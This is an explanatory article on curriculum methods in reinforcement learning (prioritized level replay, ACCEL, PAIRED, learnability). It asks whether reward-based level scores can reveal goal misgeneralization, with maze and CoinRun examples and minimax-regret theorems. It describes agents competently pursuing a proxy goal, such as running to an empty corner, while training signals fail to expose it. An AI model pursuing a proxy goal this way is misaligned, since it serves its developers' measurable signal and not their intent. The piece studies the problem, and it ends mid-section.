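# Why reward-based level scoring may miss proxy-goal pursuit

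## What are level scores, and what does it mean to pursue a proxy goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. These agents play games, steer robots and drive cars in simulators. They usually practise on many variations of a task. Some variations teach the agent far more than others, so some training systems score each variation and focus on those with high scores. The score is typically based on how much reward the agent collected, how much it could have collected, or how far off its prediction of reward was.

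An agent that has learned the wrong goal can still earn full reward on almost every variation, because the wrong goal almost always leads to the same behavior as the right one. The difference would show only in a few unusual variations, and a score computed from reward may or may not lead the training system to them.

### A mouse in a maze

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in small grid mazes. The mouse gets a reward of 1 when it reaches a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training.

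The mouse acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of each possible move in each situation. A neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network so that moves that led to more reward become more likely.

Training tries to increase the return, which is the sum of all rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, cheese after 20 steps is worth about 0.82 and cheese after 60 steps about 0.55, so a mouse that maximizes return takes the shorter route. If the highest possible return in a maze is 0.82 and the current policy gets 0.55, its regret in that maze is the difference, 0.27.

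Most experiments in this field also train a critic, a second output of the network that predicts the return from the current position. Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 at the start, but the mouse takes a slow route and gets a return of 0.55. Because the return was lower than predicted, the update makes the moves that led to it less likely. The gap between prediction and outcome is the value loss, which several level scores use.

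In a maze task, a level is one maze with its walls, the mouse's starting square and the cheese in fixed places. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) gives the examples of a robot arm, where a level is a starting arrangement of blocks, and a card game, where it is the order of the deck. For a simulated car, a level can be a recorded traffic scene. Training on many levels matters because an agent that sees too few may memorize sequences of moves that fail on other levels.

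### The curriculum loop

The basic way to supply levels is domain randomization, in which a generator draws mazes from a fixed random distribution and the mouse trains on all of them. Every level has the same constant score. Much of this training is wasted. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PACE* that random generation often produces levels that are either trivial or impossible to solve.

Unsupervised environment design, or UED, puts a selection step between the generator and the training. In its most common form the loop runs like this:

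1. The level generator produces a new maze.
2. The mouse runs through it with its current policy, while the program records the rewards and the critic's predictions.
3. The program computes a score from that record.
4. If the score is high enough, the maze goes into the level buffer, where it pushes out the lowest scorer once the buffer is full.
5. The program draws mazes from the buffer, trains the policy on them and updates their scores.

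The cycle then repeats, and a random draw usually decides whether the next round tries new mazes (steps 1 to 4) or trains on stored ones (step 5). The scores have to keep changing because a maze that was hard earlier may be easy now. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that the mix of levels therefore depends on the agent's history, so the problem the agent is learning to solve shifts while it learns.

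Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced prioritized level replay (PLR), which chooses which earlier levels to revisit without changing the generator. Its original score is the average size of the value loss over an episode. The method ranks the stored levels by score and gives each a weight of (1/rank)^(1/β), where β controls how strongly the ranking counts. On their main benchmark they set β to 0.1, which gives the second-ranked level about a thousandth of the weight of the first. This alone would concentrate replay almost entirely on the top-ranked level. To offset that, the method assigns a tenth of the replay probability in proportion to how long ago the agent last played each level, because old scores were computed with an earlier policy.

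Original PLR also trains on each new maze while scoring it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) dropped this in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. In their version, robust PLR, the agent runs through new mazes only to score them and learns only from replayed mazes. The agent therefore learns from less data, but they found that it generalized better.

ACCEL adds an editor that makes a few small random changes to a stored maze after training on it, such as adding or removing a wall. ACCEL then scores the altered maze and keeps it if the score is high. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) started their maze runs from empty rooms and let difficulty build up through successive edits. The method relies on their stated assumption that a small edit changes regret only a little, so slightly edited versions of a useful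 level are probably useful too.

The score can be replaced with another. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the current policy solves the level. By default, its method tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels.

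### Why designers score levels

Speed is the most obvious reason. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel tested PLR on Procgen, a set of sixteen arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. After training on 200 levels of each game, agents with PLR scored on average 28% higher on unseen levels than agents that sampled levels uniformly, and 76% higher when PLR was combined with a data-augmentation method. The gain was statistically significant in ten of the games. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) applied the same loop to a driving simulator that replays real traffic scenes. The agents reached a 99% success rate a billion steps sooner than with domain randomization, cutting training time by 77%.

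The other reason is robustness. An agent with a good average can still fail badly on rare levels, and a curriculum that selects for high regret targets those failures. The theory describes a game between a teacher that picks the levels with the highest regret and a student that tries to lower it. If the game reaches an equilibrium, the student has a minimax regret policy, one whose regret on its worst level is as small as possible. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues showed that when a share 1 − p of the training levels comes straight from the random generator, the worst-case regret can exceed the optimum by up to 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p). Here p is a mixing probability, not a success rate, and B⁺ and B⁻ are the upper and lower bounds on the return. Setting that share to zero removes the gap, which is the argument for robust PLR. Their proof does not cover whether training reaches the equilibrium.

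Scoring levels can produce large gains. On mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, far bigger than any in training, the ACCEL agents of Parker-Holder and colleagues succeeded 53% of the time and PLR agents 25%, while every other method failed. But in a simulated task where several robots navigate at once, Rutherford and colleagues found that the leading UED methods did no better than domain randomization, and they attributed this to the scores.

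### True goals and proxy goals

All of this work asks whether the agent becomes more capable. It mostly takes for granted what the agent will use its capability for.

In the maze, the mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, which is the true goal. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. "Go to the top-left corner" is then a proxy goal. A mouse that pursues it finds the cheese at least 999 times in 1,000, and its average return is at most 0.001 below the best possible, a difference easily lost in the noise of training. When the cheese is somewhere else, the same mouse still finds its way around the walls to the top-left corner, even though the corner is empty.

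This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent behaves competently in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal instead of the true one. A mouse that is merely incompetent also misses the cheese, but it bumps into walls or circles aimlessly because it never learned to handle unfamiliar mazes.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the distinction into a test that compares two explanations of a recorded path. One is that an agent pursuing some goal produced the path. The other is that a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule that maps each observation to a move without reference to any goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths are more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. They tried this on a 20 × 20 grid. The probability of the agent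 explanation was 0.9999 for paths that ran efficiently to the goal's old location, the same as for paths that reached the real goal. It was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they happened upon a memorized route. They generated these paths by rule rather than taking them from trained agents, so the exercise checks little beyond the definition. The calculation also becomes intractable in large environments.

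Their definition does not set a threshold for "low reward". This matters because a result can fall short of the best possible one without being harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparison with the optimum cannot separate merely suboptimal outcomes from harmful ones. They propose comparing outcomes with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. Many level scores are meant to estimate regret, which is a shortfall from the optimum.

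A wrong reward is a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates goal misspecification, where developers give a system a goal that poorly represents what they want, from goal misgeneralization, where the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. In the maze, the reward is correct. A mouse that runs to the empty corner gets no reward, so a level score could use the missing reward to detect the failure.

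### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration, from the same paper by Langosco and colleagues, uses CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a side-scrolling level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels that varied widely in everything except the position of the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall.

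The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it had learned to go right, so it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Next they trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the training levels. Randomizing the coin in just 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. To interpret the failure rates, they also measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. Even the agent that had never seen a displaced coin missed it somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so it was not completely indifferent to the coin.

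The 2% figure comes from only one game. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, the experiment also tested no share between zero and 2%, so it doesn't show how rare the displaced coins can become before the failure returns. How the levels vary matters too. The companion page to a related paper, *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows videos of a CoinRun agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and then collected it wherever it was. But videos don't show how often the agent fails, and the maze experiments of Langosco and colleagues were less encouraging. In those, the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around one corner, and the agent kept using location as its guide until that region was quite large.

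Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to learn a proxy such as "go right" instead of "get the coin" when the proxy is easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features. It is hard to say in advance which features count as simple. When they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose by color, taking the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 100 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and found that shape usually carried over more strongly than color. The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were far from random, and a single ranking score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

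In CoinRun, the critic had gone wrong as well as the policy, which matters for level scores because a score built on value loss depends on the critic. The critic predicted high returns near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions anywhere. Its mistake was not exactly the same as the policy's. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall.

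When the cheese is in its usual corner of the maze, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner can take the same path and collect the same reward at the same step. If the critic also predicts the same return for both, their value losses are the same. The curriculum loop computes its scores from exactly these records, so both mice produce the same score on this level. This raises the question of whether a score computed from reward can ever show which goal a mouse is pursuing.

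## What has to hold before a score can reveal a proxy goal?

A score computed from reward can reveal a proxy goal only on a level where pursuing that goal reduces the agent's reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalized this by sorting levels by how much reward the agent loses by pursuing the proxy goal. They proved two theorems, one about how ordinary training can leave a proxy goal in place and one about how minimax regret would remove it.

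### Levels that separate the two goals

Write θ for a level and π for a policy. V(π, θ) is the expected return of the policy on that level under the true goal, and V*(θ) is the highest expected return that any policy can get there, so the regret is V*(θ) − V(π, θ). Ṽ(π, θ) is the return that the same policy would collect if the program paid out for the proxy goal instead. Nobody trains on Ṽ. It serves only to define two types of level:

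- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes Ṽ on it also maximizes V.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximizes Ṽ on it has a V more than C below V*.

With C = 0, every level is one or the other. The maze offers examples of both.

| Maze | What a mouse can do and still be optimal for "go to the corner" | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, path open | Take a shortest path to the corner, which is also a shortest path to the cheese | Non-distinguishing |
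| Cheese elsewhere, paths open to both | Run to the corner and stay there until time runs out | Distinguishing |
| Cheese elsewhere with an open path, corner walled off | Anything, including avoiding the cheese | Distinguishing |
| Cheese walled off | Run to the corner, at no cost, because no policy can earn reward | Non-distinguishing |

How large C can be depends on how much reward is at stake. In the earlier example, cheese 20 steps away was worth 0.82. A mouse that sits in the corner gets 0, so this maze is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.82. If the cheese is 60 steps away, the limit is 0.55.

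The definition requires only that some policy optimal for the proxy goal does badly, so a distinguishing level doesn't guarantee that a particular mouse will fail on it. When the corner is walled off, for example, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants the corner, and it may reach the cheese by accident. The definition is also one-sided. In a maze with the cheese walled off, a policy optimal for the cheese may ignore the corner, but that doesn't make the level distinguishing, because the training reward can't discourage a mouse from pursuing the corner instead of the cheese there.

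Some levels fall between the two types when C is above zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also built a game in which the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. A mouse with the proxy goal values keys for their own sake. On levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, it picks up keys a little too early and opens chests a little late, so it loses only a small part of its return. On levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys it will never use. The two theorems don't cover the in-between levels, so they describe this game only approximately.

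### The zero-regret argument

Suppose every level the generator can make is non-distinguishing. The policy sees the whole maze and can behave differently in each level, so a single policy π̃ can be optimal for the proxy goal on every level. Let π* be a policy optimal for the true goal on every level.

1. On every level θ, π̃ maximizes Ṽ. By the definition of a non-distinguishing level, it also maximizes V.
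2. So V(π̃, θ) = V*(θ) = V(π*, θ), and both policies have zero regret on every level.
3. A score that depends on the policy only through its expected return has the form f(θ, V(π, θ)). It has the same value for π̃ and π* on every level.

This holds even if the program can compute regret exactly. Drawing more levels or ranking them differently doesn't help, because there is no difference in regret to find. Success rate and learnability don't distinguish the two mice in the maze either. Wherever the cheese is reachable, a mouse with zero regret reaches it every time, so p = 1 and p(1 − p) = 0 for both mice. The proof doesn't cover value loss, because value loss also depends on the critic and on the exact path. Two mice that take different shortest paths can have different value losses, but that difference need not reflect their goals.

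A mouse that is still learning does have regret on these levels, whichever goal it is learning. That regret comes from wrong turns and disappears as the mouse improves, so a curriculum that chooses levels by regret makes the mouse more capable without changing which goal it learns.

The same limit appears when a program tries to infer a goal from behavior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same expert behavior, no number of demonstrations can tell them apart. They also prove that anything computed from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data. So if the returns in a curriculum don't distinguish between two goals, no score computed from those returns can either.

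Such ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Suppose the mouse also valued a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from square s to square s′, where Φ assigns a fixed number to each square. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal, in any maze. A mouse with this altered goal would be indistinguishable from the intended one and just as good. "Go to the corner" is different because in some mazes it leads to different behavior from "get the cheese", and the mouse may meet those mazes after training. Skalse and colleagues also cite earlier findings that combining behavior from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. For a curriculum, the equivalent is to include levels on which the two goals lead to different behavior.

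### Why ordinary training can leave the proxy goal in place

Now suppose the generator occasionally produces a distinguishing level, so that a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger share, β, is C-distinguishing. Ordinary training, such as domain randomization, aims for the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels. It rarely reaches that maximum exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat it as finding some policy whose average true return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible, with all returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

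By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, some policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

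Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.5% of the training mazes, and the tolerance is 1%. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, half the tolerance, even if it fails in all of those mazes. If 90% of the mazes in deployment are C-distinguishing with C = 0.8, the same mouse loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average there.

The condition α ≤ ε is stricter than necessary. The mouse can't lose more on a distinguishing level than the best return possible there, so its training loss is at most α times the average best return on those levels. If that average is 0.82, the corner-seeking mouse stays within the tolerance until distinguishing levels make up about 1.2% of training.

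Theorem 1 shows only that such a policy exists among the acceptable ones. It doesn't show that training will find it. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a reason to expect the proxy goal to come first. They analyze an idealized learner that, after n episodes, favors the policy with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n,

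where G is the policy's average regret and λ measures how complex the policy is as represented in the network. Early on, a simple policy with some regret can beat a complex one with none. The preference switches when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in G.

When the cheese is in the corner, a corner-seeking policy and a cheese-seeking policy both have zero regret. The difference in G between the two policies therefore comes only from the other levels, and it shrinks in proportion to those levels' share of the total. Halving that share more than doubles the number of episodes the learner needs before it switches to seeking the cheese. If the share is zero, the learner never switches, which is consistent with the zero-regret argument.

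Elliott and colleagues tested the idea by training a network in an open room of 11 × 11 squares. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left at random. It then headed steadily for the top-left region, even though the cheese was usually placed at random, and collected the cheese if it could on the way. It learned to go straight to the cheese only later. At each change of behavior, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose. The room had no inner walls, though, and it is still unclear how closely real training follows the idealized learner.

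### What minimax regret would guarantee

Rare levels have little effect on an average score. Minimax regret avoids this problem by judging a policy on the level where its regret is highest. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) applied this rule, which Leonard Savage had proposed in decision theory, to level design. The paper's method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the main one, and a third network that builds levels to maximize the difference between the two agents' returns. PAIRED uses the second agent's best return in place of the best possible return.

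Regret works better here than low return alone. If the network only had to build levels on which the main agent earns little reward, it could wall off the cheese in every maze. Under regret it gains nothing by doing this, because neither agent can earn any reward in such a maze.

Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. Such a policy must exist, and the returns among successes, and among failures, must vary by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues meets the second condition. Its discount factor is 0.999 and an episode lasts at most 128 steps, so every success is worth at least 0.88 and every failure 0. A policy that runs the mouse past reachable cheese to an empty corner fails where another policy would succeed, so minimax regret would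 not select it.

The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes an adversary, a procedure that responds to each policy by choosing the levels where its regret is highest. The theorem does not require a division into success and failure.

According to Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest any policy can achieve, its average true return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This holds however many distinguishing levels deployment contains.

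The proof is short.

1. A policy that sees the level can be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. The policy in question therefore has a regret of at most ε on its worst level, and so on every level and every mixture of levels, including the mixture in deployment.
3. A regret of at most ε on a mixture means that the average return there is within ε of the best.

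With ε = 0.01, the mouse loses at most 0.01 in deployment, compared with more than 0.72 in the earlier example. One maze with C = 0.8 is enough to rule out the corner-seeking mouse, however rarely the generator would have drawn that maze, because the mouse's regret there can exceed 0.8. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every possible mixture of levels must satisfy the condition of Theorem 2.

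### What the guarantee takes for granted

The tolerance ε is much more demanding in Theorem 2 than in Theorem 1. Theorem 2 requires a policy to be within 0.01 of the best on every maze, whereas Theorem 1 required this only on average and so allowed failure in 0.5% of the mazes. A policy that meets the stricter condition already behaves well on the distinguishing levels, so Theorem 2 does not show whether a curriculum can produce such a policy in practice. The theorem also relies on four assumptions that may fail in practice.

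The adversary searches all levels, but a real curriculum can only choose among levels that its generator has sampled or edited. Jiang and colleagues say that replay methods like theirs depend completely on the quality of the levels the generator proposes, and they expect random search to become less effective in more complex domains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that designers can train on distinguishing levels once they identify them. They justify this by the wide range of situations that simulators and learned world models can now produce.

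Deployment has to stay within the same set of levels as training. If the mouse later meets a kind of maze that the generator's settings cannot describe, the worst case over the training levels does not limit what happens there. Jiang and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and add that choosing the right settings for a specific target can be very difficult.

The adversary has to know the regret. Computing it requires the best possible return on each level, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that this is intractable in complex environments because it takes an optimal policy. For the simple maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute the best return exactly with a shortest-path algorithm. For the game with keys and chests, on a grid of only 13 × 13 squares, they had to check 21,600 orders of collection for each level. Most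 practical methods estimate regret from the agent's own returns and the critic's predictions.

The reward has to be right on the distinguishing levels. These levels are unusual, so a designer is less likely to have had them in mind when writing the reward. If the reward favors the proxy goal on them, regret computed from that reward will too.

The proof also relies on the policy seeing the whole level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a weaker version for agents that see only part of it.

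They also bound the regret when the adversary is imperfect. Suppose that, for each policy, the adversary finds levels whose average regret is within η of the highest possible. If the policy's regret on those levels is within ε of the minimum, its true worst-case regret and its loss in deployment are both at most ε + η. They get a bound of the same form, ε + δ, by treating training as a game near equilibrium in which the adversary could gain at most δ by choosing other levels.

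The guarantee weakens gradually. With ε = 0.01 and an adversary that comes within η = 0.05 of the highest regret, the mouse loses at most 0.06 in deployment. But the theorem doesn't limit how large η can be. Suppose the adversary has only seen mazes with the cheese in the corner. It finds zero regret for a skilled corner-seeking mouse, but the same mouse has a regret of 0.82 in a maze where the cheese is 20 steps away somewhere else. Then η is at least 0.82 and the bound is at least 0.83, which would allow the mouse to miss cheese worth 0.82 every time. A designer who looks only at the scores would see zeros both in this case and when the mouse has learned the right goal.

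### The chain from level to score

For a score to steer training away from the proxy goal, five things have to be true of the same level.

1. The generator can make it. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, the zero-regret argument applies and no choice of score based on expected return will help.

2. The generator makes it often enough. If one maze in 100,000 is distinguishing, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 random draws contain none at all. A curriculum can replay or edit a rare level only after the generator has produced one.

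3. The reward shows the failure. The current mouse has to do worse on this level than a cheese-seeking mouse would, and the reward has to reflect that. In a maze with the corner walled off, the mouse may find the cheese by accident and get full reward.

4. The estimate registers the failure. The loss of reward has to produce a high score even though the program doesn't know the best possible return. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and they propose a replacement that outperformed them in their tests.

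5. The level outranks others. The buffer has limited room, and PLR's rank weighting is so steep that the tenth-ranked level gets one ten-billionth of the weight of the first, even if their scores are almost equal. Levels that no policy can improve on can also get in the way. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that once an agent has reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret, an adversary that maximizes regret goes on choosing levels where the regret cannot fall any further. Learning stops, although the agent could still improve on other levels.

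If all five conditions hold, the level enters training, and the arithmetic of Theorem 1 gives a rough estimate of the share of such levels needed. Suppose the curriculum raises the share of C-distinguishing levels to q. A mouse that fails on all of them loses more than qC on average, so it falls outside the tolerance once qC reaches ε. With C = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, this happens at q = 1.25%, 2.5 times the original 0.5%. A mouse that has partly learned to seek the cheese is harder to exclude. If it fails on only one in five distinguishing levels and loses 0.8 each time, it stays within the tolerance until those levels make up 6.25% of training.

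## What does each score read on a level where the proxy fails?

Suppose the generator produces a distinguishing level and the reward on it is correct. The cheese is away from the corner and the mouse can reach both, but it runs to the corner and stays there. Its true regret is then as high as possible on this level. However, true regret is seldom available to a curriculum, and the scores used in its place range from high to negative on this level.

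### What each score computes

True regret is V*(θ) − V(π, θ). The second term is easy to estimate by running the policy a few times and averaging the returns. The first term is the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so most of the scores below use a substitute for it.

One replacement is the best return that the agent has ever achieved on the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the result the max-latest estimate:

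max-latest = highest return recorded on the level − average return of the current policy.

They chose it to represent what current methods can do without special knowledge of the task. Their comparison method, oracle-latest, uses the exact best return instead of the recorded one, so it equals true regret apart from sampling noise.

Several other scores use the critic. Write v(s) for the return that the critic predicts from situation s, and r for the reward at a step. The surprise at step t is

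δ_t = r_t + γv(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t),

which is positive when things have just turned out better than the critic predicted. Adding up the surprises from step t to the end of the episode gives the advantage:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls the weight given to later surprises. (It is unrelated to the complexity measure λ in the previous section.) With λ = 1, the advantage is the return from step t onward minus the critic's prediction.

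The original PLR score is the absolute value loss, which averages the size of the advantage over the T steps of an episode:

absolute value loss = (1/T) Σ |A_t|.

Jiang and colleagues assumed in the original PLR paper that a large error in either direction means there is much to learn. Taking absolute values also stops errors in opposite directions from canceling.

In the robust PLR paper, Jiang and colleagues point out that this quantity does not generally correspond to regret and can steer long training toward policies with erratic returns. They used two other scores instead. Positive value loss keeps only the steps where the outcome beat the prediction:

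positive value loss = (1/T) Σ max(A_t, 0).

The idea is that a return above the prediction shows how much more the agent could be getting. The authors call this estimate highly biased, because it depends on what the current, possibly poor, policy happens to do. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, reduces that dependence by using R_max, the highest return recorded on the level so far:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − v(s_t)).

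Mead and colleagues argue that positive value loss looks in the wrong direction. It is high where the agent does better than expected, whereas on a hard level the agent will usually do worse. Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), measures the shortfall. Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 at some point in an episode that ends with nothing. In a maze without randomness, the mouse could return to that point by the same moves. If the critic was right about the current policy, a return of at least 0.8 was available. MNA finds the highest such estimate along the path and subtracts what the mouse actually got. With λ = 1, the shortfall at step t is

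G_t = max(v(s_t), r_t + γv(s_{t+1}), …, full return from t) − full return from t.

The score is the average of G_t over the episode, but the program sets it to zero if the agent has never solved the level. For smaller λ, the score averages the same calculation over shorter stretches of the path.

Rutherford and colleagues interpret learnability, p(1 − p), as an expected improvement, where p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Learnability is also the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is rather than estimating regret. Rutherford and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the levels with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected gain at each training step.

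In PAIRED, the main agent is called the protagonist and the second agent the antagonist, and the score is

two-agent regret = return of the antagonist − return of the protagonist.

Dennis and colleagues let both agents try each level several times, then subtract the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. The network that builds the levels therefore gets the highest reward for levels that Yuan and colleagues describe as challenging yet solvable.

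### One level, seven readings

PAIRED's score depends on what the antagonist does, so we treat it separately. For the other seven scores, we assume that reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting, the critic predicts 0.8 at every step, and λ = 1. The advantage is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 at every step of a successful attempt and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 at every step of a failed one. The last column gives the scores on an ordinary level, where the cheese is in the corner and the same mouse always succeeds.

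| Score | Distinguishing level, p = 0 | Distinguishing level, p = 0.1 | Ordinary level, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Max-latest | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| MaxMC | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Absolute value loss | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Maximised negative advantage | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

At p = 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds and contributes 0.2 to positive value loss, for an average of 0.02 over all attempts. The other nine fail and each contribute 0.8 to MNA, for an average of 0.72. Absolute value loss counts both kinds of error, so it is the sum, 0.74. The figures for max-latest and MaxMC assume that the program has recorded at least one success.

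In the two columns for the distinguishing level, true regret rises from 0.9 to 1 when the mouse goes from finding the cheese one time in ten to never finding it. Of the six practical scores, only absolute value loss rises with it. The other five drop to zero or below, because they can detect failures only if the agent sometimes succeeds. Max-latest and MaxMC are computed using a estimate of a good return that comes from past successes. Positive value loss excludes any attempt that goes worse than predicted. Learnability has p as a factor, and MNA stays at zero until the agent has solved the level once. These five scores can therefore detect a mouse that pursues the corner imperfectly, but not one that always pursues it.

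A curriculum ranks levels against each other, so the ordinary level's score matters too. With a fixed critic, positive value loss is 0.2p, so it rises as the mouse gets better. The ordinary level, which the mouse has mastered, scores ten times as high as the distinguishing level at p = 0.1. MaxMC gives the two levels the same score. Mead and colleagues trace this to both scores avoiding unsolvable levels by favoring high returns, which in practice means favoring levels the agent already solves. Learnability does better, since a mastered level scores zero. But it gives the distinguishing level 0.09 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, well below the 0.25 it gives any ordinary level that the mouse solves half the time.

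Absolute value loss looks like the best of the practical scores, but it depends on setting λ = 1 to rank the level where the proxy fails above an ordinary one. Suppose λ = 0.95 and an episode lasts 128 steps. The mouse reaches the corner early and waits. The critic keeps predicting 0.8, so the only surprise comes when time runs out and the predicted reward disappears. Sixty steps before the end, that surprise has only about 5% of its full weight, and the absolute value loss averages about 0.12 over the whole episode. On an ordinary level that the mouse solves in 20 steps, the surprise is only 0.2, but it affects a larger share of a much shorter episode, so the average is about 0.13. The level where the mouse fails completely therefore ranks slightly below one it has mastered.

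### What one lucky success changes

A mouse that heads for the corner may still reach the cheese, either on the way or through a random move. Suppose this happens in 1% of attempts. In 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, every attempt fails and every score is the same as at p = 0. It takes 69 attempts to make at least one success more likely than not, and about 300 to make it 95% likely.

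A single success can sharply raise the scores that keep a record of it. If the next batch of attempts all fail, Max-latest goes from 0 to 1, close to the true regret of 0.99. MaxMC goes from −0.8 to 0.2, and MNA from 0 to about 0.79. Learnability and positive value loss keep no record of past successes. One success in 20 attempts gives an estimated learnability of 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 and a positive value loss of 0.01, and both return to zero after the next batch without a success.

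A record helps only if the program keeps the level. In robust PLR, the agent tries a new maze briefly, and if it never succeeds, the maze gets a low score. If that score is zero while the buffer is full of mazes with positive scores, the program discards the maze. A random generator is very unlikely to draw the same maze again, so the agent gets no further chance to succeed on it. ACCEL edits mazes from the buffer, so a discarded maze leaves no variants either.

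Original PLR gives low-scoring levels more chances when it trains on a fixed set of levels, because a tenth of its replay is based on how long ago the agent last played each level. With the 200 levels of the Procgen runs, a level at the bottom of the ranking comes up roughly once in 2,000 replays. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a lucky success, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, or about 200,000 replays. That chance may also shrink as the mouse gets better at running straight to the corner.

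Max-latest therefore depends heavily on when a distinguishing level first appears. Early in training, the mouse wanders and sometimes reaches cheese placed away from the corner. If the program stores such a maze then, its record contains a return of 1, and its score rises toward 1 as the mouse learns to go to the corner instead. An identical maze that arrives later, when the mouse no longer wanders, scores zero.

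An agent is less likely to succeed by luck in tasks that need several steps. In the keys-and-chests game, the distinguishing levels have far fewer chests than the others, so an agent focused on collecting keys seldom gets a high return by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give this as the reason max-latest did poorly in that game.

### Why a level that the agent has never solved scores zero

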